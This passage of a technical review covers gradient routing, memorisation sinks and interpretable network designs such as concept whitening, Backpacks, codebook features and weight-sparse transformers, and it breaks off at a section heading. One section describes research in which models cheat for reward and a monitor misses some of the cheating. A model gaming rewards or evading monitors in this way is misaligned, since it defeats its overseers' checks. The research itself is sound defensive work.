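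### Masking parameters instead of activations

Selective Gradient Masking, the method from Shilov and colleagues introduced earlier, is designed for this situation. It treats confident and uncertain labels differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Normal | Gradients of the other weights set to zero | Learn | Do not learn |
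| Unlabelled or uncertain | Normal | Normal | Learn | Learn |
| Labelled retain | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Do not learn | Learn |

The two-neuron network shows why they mask the gradients of parameters. Masking neuron 2's activation still let v₂ and u learn from the routed example. If neither weight is reserved, a parameter mask holds both at 1, and deleting neuron 1 afterwards gives exactly the original 0.5. The activation mask also halved the gradient for u, because no signal came back through neuron 2. With a parameter mask, the software computes every gradient normally and then discards those for weights outside the reserved set, so u can learn from its full gradient if it is reserved.

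### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They labelled a quarter of the English text as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish text into the unlabelled group to imitate a classifier that misses some of the forget data. A model can have a high loss on Spanish simply because it gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities, so they trained a bias on the model's output scores to correct for this before measuring the loss.

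At every error rate, the method kept more English and removed more Spanish than the original form of gradient routing. It also removed more Spanish than data filtering whenever some Spanish was unlabelled, although filtering kept more English. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model's final English loss was roughly equal to the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. Its Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish stories.

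They then estimated leakage, which here means how much the rest of the network had learned from unlabelled Spanish text and is different from concept leakage. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

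For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Larger models consistently leaked less across sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, since a larger model trained on filtered data may need a more accurate filter. But the range of sizes was narrow, and all the models were tiny by current standards. The leakage estimates also left out the correction for very low probabilities, so the true rates could be higher.

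Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage in an 800-million-parameter model when half the labels were missing. On removed subjects, this model performed like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data performed like one 85% of the way through.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

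Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no artificial labeling errors because the labels were already imperfect. Wikipedia's topic classifier gives each article one main subject, so articles on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology without being labeled as biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

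The masked model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model, both at the end of training and when compared at equal performance on other subjects. It also finished with a lower loss than the strictly filtered model on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It had therefore kept some of what the strict filter discarded without keeping the biology that came with it. However, it trained about 6% more slowly on general knowledge.

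The higher biology loss was spread over many tokens, so a few extreme failures do not explain it. Relearning the removed biology took about as long as it did after strict filtering. All these measurements are of prediction loss, however, and the models were too small to test meaningfully whether they could help someone do something dangerous with biology.

### Is absorption the cause?

Several research groups have found, on several datasets, that routing tolerates missing labels, but the explanation is less certain. Shilov and colleagues tested it by feeding a trained model Spanish and English stories with all the masks switched off and comparing the sizes of the gradients. Relative to their own size, the reserved weights received much larger gradients from Spanish stories than the other weights did, as absorption predicts. However, the other weights received gradients of similar size from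 both languages. If only size mattered, they should have learned far more from unlabelled Spanish text than they did. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too. They ran this test on a model trained with perfect labels, so it doesn't directly show how a model learns when labels are missing.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* raises further doubts. In its experiments, models can earn reward by cheating, and a monitor detects only some forms of cheating. Attempts that the monitor flags update only a removable set of added neurons, called the forget adapter. Deleting the adapter often suppresses undetected forms of cheating as well, and absorption is only one of three possible reasons:

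- A model that already earns full reward from a detectable cheat gains little by discovering another, so undetected cheats may seldom appear in training. This cannot apply to fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, where the method also worked.
- The adapter may already make an undetected cheat likely, in which case the whole network learns less from seeing one. The paper calls this inoculation.
- The adapter may take a larger share of whatever update remains. The paper reserves the word absorption for this.

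By these definitions, the two-neuron calculation is an example of inoculation, since the network's error falls to zero. The gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues measured are evidence about the narrower kind of absorption, but exploratory runs in toy reinforcement learning environments did not show the same strong separation. Roland and colleagues say that nobody has yet confirmed that absorption is why their method tolerates missing labels. The mechanism matters to developers because each one could fail under different conditions. All of them depend on the labelled cases resembling the unlabelled ones. If what the adapter learns from detected cheats doesn't carry over to undetected ones, deleting the adapter won't remove the undetected cheats.

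### When the rest of the network depends on the location

Putting knowledge in its own parameters doesn't guarantee that a developer can delete those parameters safely. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to separate memorised text from general language ability. They trained a model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. The repeated stories could update only one group of MLP neurons, and the other stories could update only the rest.

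The model performed worse on new stories than an ordinarily trained one, even before anything was deleted. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. This happens because the forward pass is unchanged, so the general neurons learn to correct the error left after the memorisation neurons have contributed, and come to depend on them. In the two-neuron network, neuron 2 can settle at 0.5 because neuron 1 supplies the other 1.5. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified linear network.

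Their partition was stricter than the one in Expand-Route-Ablate, where retain data can update every neuron. Withholding good prose from the general neurons also caused part of the loss in general ability, which is a drawback when the confined data are repeated stories but may be the aim when they concern virology. Co-adaptation is the more general problem, and most routing methods include some remedy for it. Cloud and colleagues fine-tune briefly after ablation, while Shilov and colleagues zero the reserved weights on labelled retain data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* trains the model part of the time with the forget adapter switched off. Without that step, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of six toy environments, although the step made no significant difference in a model with 8 billion parameters.

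Ghosal and colleagues divide MLP neurons into two groups instead of masking gradients directly. Most are shared and learn from every text. The rest are memorisation sinks, and each text has its own fixed subset of them that is active whenever the text appears. Details specific to one text tend to fade from the shared neurons because training on other texts overwrites them. They last longer in that text's sinks, which are active less often. Once the sinks predict those details, the shared neurons receive little training signal to relearn them. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on particular sinks, because different sinks are active at different times.

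In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Performance on new stories remained close to that of ordinarily trained models. The method needs a way to recognise the same text each time it appears. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but not when 50% did.

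*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), extends the design to about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a model with 1 billion parameters. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activates 100 of the sinks. Switching off an article's sinks mostly removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained, much as retraining without the article would. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan argue that gradient masking prevents the model from learning jointly from different sources and needs separate neurons for every source.

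The objection is strong when there are millions of sources, but sinks solve a somewhat different problem. They leave shared facts in place, which is right for deleting a single article but wrong for removing virology, where the most important facts appear in many articles. To remove virology with sinks, the developer would first have to group all the virology texts into one source, which requires the same topic labels as gradient routing.

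### Moving knowledge after training

These methods require the developer to know what to isolate before the network learns it. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) considers an image classifier whose owner discovers after training that some of the data were corrupted. The method adds new neurons, uses the known corrupted examples to push the corruption out of the original network, and then fine-tunes on the entire training set. During fine-tuning, all known corrupted examples share one path through the new neurons, which is meant to make the undiscovered ones use the same path. Finally, the new neurons are deleted.

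The experiments covered random wrong labels, swaps between two classes, and a hidden pattern that made the classifier choose a particular class. The share of corrupted examples that were known ranged from 10% to 100%. On average, the repaired network classified 81.2% of the corrupted images correctly. A network retrained from scratch without the known bad examples classified 53.6% correctly, because the undiscovered ones corrupted it too. Both networks were about 90.5% accurate on clean images.

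Redirection accounts for only a small part of this improvement. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data and kept the rest of the procedure, the repaired network still classified 77.3% of the corrupted images correctly. The experiments also used small ten-class classifiers, whose owners can easily keep the full training set and go through it again.

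## Which other designs make a network's parts readable?

Like concept bottlenecks and gradient routing, concept whitening starts with a concept that a developer has named. Most other designs for readable networks restrict how a network can store or combine information and leave people to name the parts after training. The designs also differ in whether they set a concept's location before training and whether the network has to use the readable parts.

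### Concept whitening

Rotation alone can't separate concepts whose directions aren't already perpendicular. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, get around this by changing the angles first. Their module replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier and works in three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract the average activation, then rescale the space so that every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated.
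2. Rotate: whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so choose the rotation that gives images of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis.
3. Alternate: train the rest of the network on its main task, pausing every 20 batches to update the rotation using images of the concepts.

Suppose a layer's centred activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Images of aeroplanes average (10, 1) and images of beds average (10, −1), so their directions are 11 degrees apart. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10. The averages become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and a 45-degree rotation then puts each on its own axis, at (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). Real concepts rarely separate this neatly, because whitening decorrelates the activations as a whole rather than the averages of particular concepts.

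The concept images can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues used cropped photographs of everyday objects to label axes in networks that classify scenes. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in every network they tried, the deepest of which was DenseNet161. In a smaller network with seven concepts, they divided the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio averaged 0.35 with whitening and 0.94 without it. Training individual axes of the ordinary network to identify the concepts lowered the ratio only to 0.85, so a concept loss alone did little to separate the directions.

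Later layers may still not use a concept's axis. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues shuffled an axis's values between images and divided the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A ratio near 1 means the network wasn't using the axis. Shuffling the aeroplane axis made the network worse at recognising airfields but had almost no effect on recognising bedrooms.

An axis's name can also be misleading. In the second layer, the aeroplane axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. In early layers, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the bed axis. By the sixteenth layer, the images with the highest values on each axis showed the object it was named after.

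### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, use no concept labels. They give each word in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which depend only on the word itself. A transformer reads the text and assigns a weight of zero or more to every sense of every word so far. The model adds up the weighted vectors, and a linear step turns the total into a score for each possible next word:

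score of word y = Σⱼ Σₛ αⱼₛ (Cⱼₛ · E_y)

Cⱼₛ is sense s of the j-th word in the text, αⱼₛ is its weight, and E_y is the output vector for word y. Context affects only the weights, so a sense vector favours the same next words wherever it appears. Every prediction is a weighted sum of sense vectors, with no residual channel. However, the weights come from an ordinary transformer, so it is still just as hard to tell why a particular sense gets a high weight.

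The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that sets the weights. The Backpack's perplexity was 20.1, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. Hewitt and colleagues inspected the trained model and found that sense 10 of many occupation words carried a gender stereotype. They gave the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. The average ratio was 4.34, where 1 would mean no bias. Setting sense 10 of the occupation word to zero lowered the average to 2.88.

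More than half of the excess over 1 therefore remained, and in this design it can only have reached the output through other sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues also call the stereotype's placement in sense 10 incidental. With the same training objective, another run could put it in sense 4 or divide it among several senses.

### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) restricts a pretrained model's activations to sums of vectors, called codes, from a learned list. The method adds such a list after the model's attention heads or MLP blocks. For each token, the model replaces the original output with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. Fine-tuning adjusts both the codes and the model.

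Each code is either in the sum or absent from it, so it can't carry information in small differences of strength the way the bird classifier's scores of 0.62 and 0.58 did. Several codes together can still carry information that none carries alone, just as a large set of hard-valued concepts can.

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on sequences of digits from an artificial machine with 100 states, where they knew which features the model needed. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but its codes included detectors for individual states and for 686 combinations of a state and a digit. When a state's code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best-matching neurons. Replacing the codes in all the MLP layers with those for another state made the model's predictions almost entirely match that state. Doing this in only one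 layer had a much smaller effect, so the information was spread over several layers.

The largest model had 410 million parameters and used eight codes at a time in each attention head. Its loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.41 to 2.74. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that stayed active throughout passages on one topic. Activating the football codes in eight attention heads raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. This model had no codebooks in its MLP blocks, so information about football could also bypass the codes through those blocks and the residual stream.

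### Prototype layers

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, connect each readable part to examples from the training data. Their design, PRISM, keeps an ordinary transformer and describes its final hidden state z using learned vectors called prototypes:

1. The model measures the cosine similarity between z and every prototype pᵢ, then keeps the few largest positive values as activations aᵢ.
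2. It adds up the active prototypes and assigns the remainder to a residual, r = z − Σ aᵢpᵢ.
3. Training penalises a large residual. Two clustering losses also pull each prototype towards the hidden state of a real token, and each token's hidden state towards a prototype.

In a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the clustering losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest token from 0.18 to 0.99. People can therefore interpret a prototype by reading the training passages that activate it most. Ley and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 label the prototypes after training.

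The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which 32 can be active at once. After training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, it averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.89% for a matching ordinary model. On a second dataset, it scored 47.32% and the ordinary model scored 49.67%.

As in Steerling-8B, the parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the decomposition alone doesn't make the model rely on its prototypes. Ley and colleagues measured this reliance by removing each part in turn. In the children's story model, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The model therefore relies mostly on its prototypes, but the unlabelled residual still matters, because without it the model typically gives the right token only about half its former probability.

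Allowing more active prototypes makes the residual less important but each prototype less specific. With 64 active prototypes instead of 16, removing the residual raised the loss by only 0.20, but the active prototypes ranked the correct next word much lower among the words they promoted.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restrict the connections between a network's parts. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tighten the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

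Sparsity discourages the rotations that ordinary training permits. Suppose two neurons are each connected to a different input with a weight of 1, which takes two connections. Rotating them by 45 degrees connects both neurons to both inputs, which takes four. The rotated version can support the same predictions, but it leaves fewer connections for the network to use elsewhere. But swapping the two neurons still takes only two connections, so sparsity doesn't determine which neuron holds which concept.

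Gao, Rajaram and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple Python tasks. They deleted as many parts as they could while keeping the loss on the task low, and held each deleted part at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

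Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This suggests that a very long nested list should dilute the signal and cause an error, which it did, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. Such a correct prediction about unusual inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

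*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But in circuits for harder tasks, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues often found a concept spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They have not yet managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

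### With and without concept labels

| Design | Concept named in advance | Place fixed in advance | Use by the network guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Yes | Yes, one axis per concept | No |
| Backpacks | No | No | Yes, for the sense vectors as a whole |
| Codebook features | No | No | Partly, as information can bypass the codes |
| PRISM | No | No | No, because of the residual |
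| Weight-sparse transformers | No | No | Yes, for the sparse weights as a whole |

Even a "yes" in the last column doesn't guarantee that the network uses a particular concept from a particular part.

The four unsupervised designs do not need labelled concepts, and they can reveal features that nobody would have thought to list. For example, one code in a model trained on children's stories activated on the word "the" in descriptions of fighting, but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". PRISM's prototypes include some for the start of web addresses and others for years. Another discovery, the bracket-averaging method, would probably not have been on a list of concepts.

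But a developer who wants to monitor virology can't be sure that any of these designs will give virology its own part of the network. In one PRISM model with 1,024 prototypes, the prototype that contributed most to a sentence about a dragon favoured words such as "story", "bird" and "new". With 4,096 prototypes, it favoured "prince", "knight" and "dragon". So whether a concept gets its own prototype can depend on how many prototypes the model has. A concept can also be spread over many prototypes. Ley and colleagues used a keyword filter to search 16,384 prototypes for ones associated with sexual content, and it returned 86.

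Retraining may also change the result. Shani cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of the features found by sparse autoencoders reappeared when researchers retrained the autoencoders with a different random seed. Sparse autoencoders analyse finished models, so the finding doesn't directly apply to codes or prototypes, but codes and prototypes are also learned without labels.

Labels let a developer reserve a place for virology before training, but they don't ensure that the network can represent it there, as the early aeroplane axis shows. Shani adds that fixing categories too early may merge concepts that a model would otherwise have learned to distinguish. Shani leaves open whether larger models or further training would reduce this problem.

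Gao, Meng and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers have tested most intrinsically interpretable designs, including codebook features, only at small or moderate scale. They say weight sparsity is difficult to scale, and suggest that Backpacks may struggle when word senses interact in ways that a sum can't express. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the transformer could adjust for this, for instance by recognising a negation and changing the weights, but they say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers or would stay competitive at larger sizes. Shani doesn't rank the designs by size in a position paper on the subject, and notes that no shared benchmark exists for comparing them.

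PRISM is the largest language model in the table. Like Steerling-8B, which is five times larger, it adds its readable parts just before the output. This probably makes both models easier to scale than designs that constrain every layer, but it also leaves most of the computation unexplained.

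## What does imposed structure cost?

Imposed structure can worsen a network's predictions, take more compute, require someone to label concepts, and damage abilities that overlap with the localized one. A developer can often make up for worse predictions by training for longer, so the fairest test compares two networks that are trained with the same compute and differ only in the imposed structure.

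### Models with and without the concept module

Madsen and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They trained two designs of language model with and without the concept module, using the same web text and optimizer. One design was autoregressive, which means it writes from left to right, and the other was a masked diffusion model like Steerling-8B.

For each of the four versions, they set four compute budgets, counted in arithmetic operations. Within a budget, they trained four to six models of different sizes and gave the smaller ones more text, so that total compute stayed within 15% of the target. A model that is too small can't make good use of its text, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. They estimated that lowest loss for each budget and fitted a power law to the four results:

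lowest loss = a × C^α

C is the compute budget. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Design | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute, without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability constraints introduce "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

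### Is the offset small and fixed?

The offset is in the exponent, so its effect compounds as compute grows, whereas that description suggests that a concept model's loss is always slightly higher than its plain counterpart's. If an autoregressive concept model starts with a loss 5% above the plain model's, then on the fitted slopes the two losses would be equal after a 130-fold increase in compute, and the concept model's would be lower after that. For the diffusion pair, a 13-fold increase would be enough. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the module eventually improves predictions.

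Madsen and colleagues offer a more believable explanation. The concept list stays the same length whatever the size of the model, so the module makes up most of a small model. Adding it to the smallest transformer raises the parameter count from 9.2 million to 82.8 million, 89% of which belong to the module. By their compute formula, the module nearly triples the compute needed to process a token at that size, but adds only about 4% at 5 billion parameters. On a fixed compute budget, a small concept model therefore trains on much less text than a plain model with the same transformer. This inflates the loss at small sizes, and the slope looks steep because the effect shrinks as models grow.

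Steerling-8B's result suggests that the steep slope does not last. The power law, extended to the model's training compute, predicts a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, which includes a minimum loss, predicted 2.61. Closing the remaining gap of 0.11 would take about 1.8 times the compute on the fitted slope, and more on a flatter one. Some of the gap may come from Steerling-8B's different data and training schedule.

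The estimated floors don't settle the question either. For the autoregressive model, they are 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. For the diffusion model, they are 2.66 and 1.94. A floor should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both models in a pair train on the same text, so it would be odd if the module really lowered it this much. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% interval for the diffusion model with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

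Comparing actual losses at the largest budget that both members of a pair share would be more informative, because the module's overhead matters least there. The plain models' budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and the concept models' from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude, but these budgets span a factor of about 50, and the pairs overlap only between 10¹⁹ and roughly 10²⁰. They plot the losses without stating the gap at the top of that range, and readers can't infer it from the exponents, which describe how fast the losses fall, not how high they are. The study is some evidence against a penalty that grows quickly with scale, but it does not establish how large the penalty is or that it stays constant.

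Madsen and colleagues also used these models to check whether the interpretability metrics get worse as compute grows, and found that all four improved in both designs. Larger models were mainly better at predicting concept labels and separating the known and unknown parts, while more training text mainly improved the match between concept embeddings and suitable words. No single split of a compute budget between model size and training text is therefore best for every metric.

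Extrapolating to Steerling-8B worked well for some metrics. The fit against compute predicted a concept contribution of 91.5% and an alignment score of 3.87, close to the measured 87.6% and 3.77. Independence loss was harder to predict. The measured 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit that treated model size and amount of training text as separate variables.

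### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared the mid-trained Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
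| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

They estimate that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B scored about 6 points below the average of the six, which is respectable given its budget. But its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0% before mid-training on a mixture with more mathematics and code, so the lead is probably due more to the choice of data than to the architecture. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, where five comparable models ranged from 27.9 to 55.4.

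None of this shows how much, if at all, the concept module hurts performance, because Madsen and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it. The gap to stronger models could come from the smaller budget, the diffusion design, the data or the module. Some of the training difficulties clearly had other causes. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak during pretraining, and Madsen and colleagues traced the decline to a schedule that hid too many of the input tokens. The score recovered after they changed the schedule and the data.

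In the one paired test at full size, adding a short phase that trains the model to respond to steering left its scores on five benchmarks nearly unchanged. This suggests that steering training does little harm to performance once the module exists, but the test doesn't measure how adding the module itself affects performance.

The scaling study and the benchmarks also measure a loose form of the constraint, because the residual channel can carry whatever the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues kept that channel because removing it reduced capability too much. Forcing every prediction through concepts therefore appears to reduce capability considerably more than the small offset for Steerling-8B indicates.

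### What labels cost

A 24-billion-parameter model tagged a sample of Steerling-8B's training text, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model then labelled the full corpus. Running a model over text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with the smaller model therefore took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B. Using the larger model for the full corpus would have taken about 7.2 × 10²² operations, nearly as many as training Steerling-8B.

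The labels that took less compute to produce averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived from the larger model's tags. The compute estimate leaves out the work of building the concept list and checking it with human raters.

Gradient routing can use much simpler labels. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets by subject, treating a collection of virology papers as virology and files in the programming language Lisp as specialised code. This takes almost no work per token, but it leaves any virology in the general web text unlabelled.

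### What gradient routing costs

When Shilov and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking to remove biology knowledge, the model needed about 6% more compute to reach the same loss on other subjects. Some slowdown is unavoidable, because processing labelled forget data uses compute without updating the general weights. Biology was only a small part of the training text, so the slowdown could be larger for a subject that makes up more of it.

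Roland and colleagues measured how GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which gives each subject its own removable group of neurons, affects performance. They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss as the GRAM model. For example, if a GRAM model finishes with a loss of 3.0 on virology, and an ordinary model trained on all the data reaches that loss halfway through its training, the GRAM model's compute ratio on virology is 0.5. Developers want a ratio near 1 for general text and for subjects they keep, and a low ratio for subjects they remove.

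The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Roland and colleagues averaged the results over five versions, one with all four subjects removed and four that each kept a single subject. They compared GRAM with data filtering and with LoRA, which here means adding a small set of weights for each subject to a frozen model trained on none of the four subjects.

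| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Full training runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 1 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 1 |

On general text, GRAM performed like an ordinary model that had stopped training about 4% early, a ratio of about 0.96. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of this research, reports that removal did not degrade general performance. That is just within the uncertainty of 0.042 on GRAM's ratio. But GRAM scored below data filtering on general text at all seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, by between 0.006 and 0.031, so there is probably a small loss. The loss is larger for a user with access to all four modules. With all of them switched on, the ratio for general text fell to 0.902, compared with 0.761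 for LoRA.

These ratios already include the extra compute that the modules use, because Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training so that its total compute matched the ordinary model's. The four modules also increase the number of stored parameters by about a quarter. GRAM adds modest overhead for a developer who needs only one version of a model, but it saves a great deal of compute for one who needs several, because filtering requires a separate training run for each version.

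GRAM's advantage over filtering on the subjects kept is harder to interpret. Roland and colleagues suggest that learning one subject helps with the others, since GRAM trains on all four and each filtered model trains on at most one. But they also trained GRAM on each subject's text at three or four times its natural share. They did this because their software combined gradients from several batches in a way that let general text dilute the modules' updates.

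In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, without the extra repetition, fixing that problem raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and on general text from 0.94 to 0.99. The ratio on removed subjects barely changed. This implementation detail mattered more than the choice between GRAM and filtering did in the main experiment. It also explains GRAM's odd score of 1.506 on virology at 5 billion parameters. That run used the corrected software but kept the extra repetition, so its score isn't evidence that GRAM's benefits grow with scale.

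### What "30% compute efficiency" means

An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues describes GR-MoE (gradient-routed mixture-of-experts), a predecessor of GRAM, and reports "30% compute efficiency on forget capabilities". If the figure uses the later paper's compute ratio, it means that after removal the model predicts text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 30% of the way through training. A lower figure would mean more complete removal. The figure does not measure compute added or saved in training.

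The figure also doesn't mean that 30% of a dangerous skill remains, because part of predicting a virology paper is knowing English and how scientific papers are written, which a model learns from the general data. Even data filtering left a ratio of 0.530 on removed subjects in the later experiment. The ratio also compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and larger ordinary models are better at everything. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, their larger models still predict the removed subjects better than their smaller ones do.

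### Subjects that overlap

GRAM has a setting that controls how often the general weights may learn from a labelled subject. Roland and colleagues varied it in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with story topics as the subjects.

| Share of labelled batches that update the general weights | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
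| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Stricter isolation removed more of the targeted concept but made the model worse at everything else, because text on a particular topic also teaches general skills, which the general weights miss when they can't learn from that text. The main experiments used settings of 30% for the stories and 50% for the real data.

How much a developer can remove also depends heavily on the subject. In the 800-million-parameter model with only virology switched on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Little else in the training data resembles Lisp, but a model can probably learn much of what appears in cybersecurity papers from general text about computers. Filtering has the same limit. Among the story topics, removing "Bygone Eras" left a ratio of 0.90 with either method, while removing "A Deadline or Time Limit" left 0.64 with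 filtering and 0.61 with GRAM.

A developer could remove more cybersecurity knowledge by also routing general material on networks and operating systems to the module, but trusted users without the module would then lose ordinary computing knowledge. Anthropic and Roland et al. both acknowledge that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general ones for any method to separate cleanly.

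Average loss on general text is a poor way to detect this kind of damage. Web text made up 83% of the training tokens in the 800-million-parameter experiment, and general scientific papers only 1%. If removing virology also damaged a model's grasp of immunology, the average might hardly change. Shilov and colleagues' separate measurements on medicine, chemistry and the environment are more useful, although their models were smaller. Both groups measured prediction loss, which doesn't show whether a model without the removed subject could still help with, for example, routine medical questions.

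### When structure improves performance

Models with imposed structure sometimes perform better. Interchange intervention training improved generalisation on the digit puzzle MNIST-PVR, and concept bottlenecks performed better on bird photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. In the 200-million-parameter comparison, GRAM beat an ordinary model on the subjects it kept.

In the digit puzzle, knowing the causal structure seems to matter more than localization, since data augmentation used the same causal model without assigning locations and did almost as well. Concept bottlenecks also receive concept labels, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

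GRAM has no causal model, but it has extra neurons for each subject, which may be why it can outperform an ordinary model on those subjects. In the story experiment, stricter localization did not produce the gain, since confining each topic entirely to its module lowered performance on the retained topics from 1.04 to 0.88. Separating the effect of localization from that of the extra neurons would require ordinary networks with the same labels and number of extra neurons, but no assigned locations.

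## Does imposed structure survive further training?

Most of the experiments described so far examined a network right after the training that imposed its structure. A language model usually goes through several more stages before deployment, such as reinforcement learning and instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example conversations. During these stages, a designated location might stop representing its assigned concept, either even with the auxiliary losses still on or only once the developer drops them. Knowledge that ablation removed might also come back.

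### Steerling-8B through three stages

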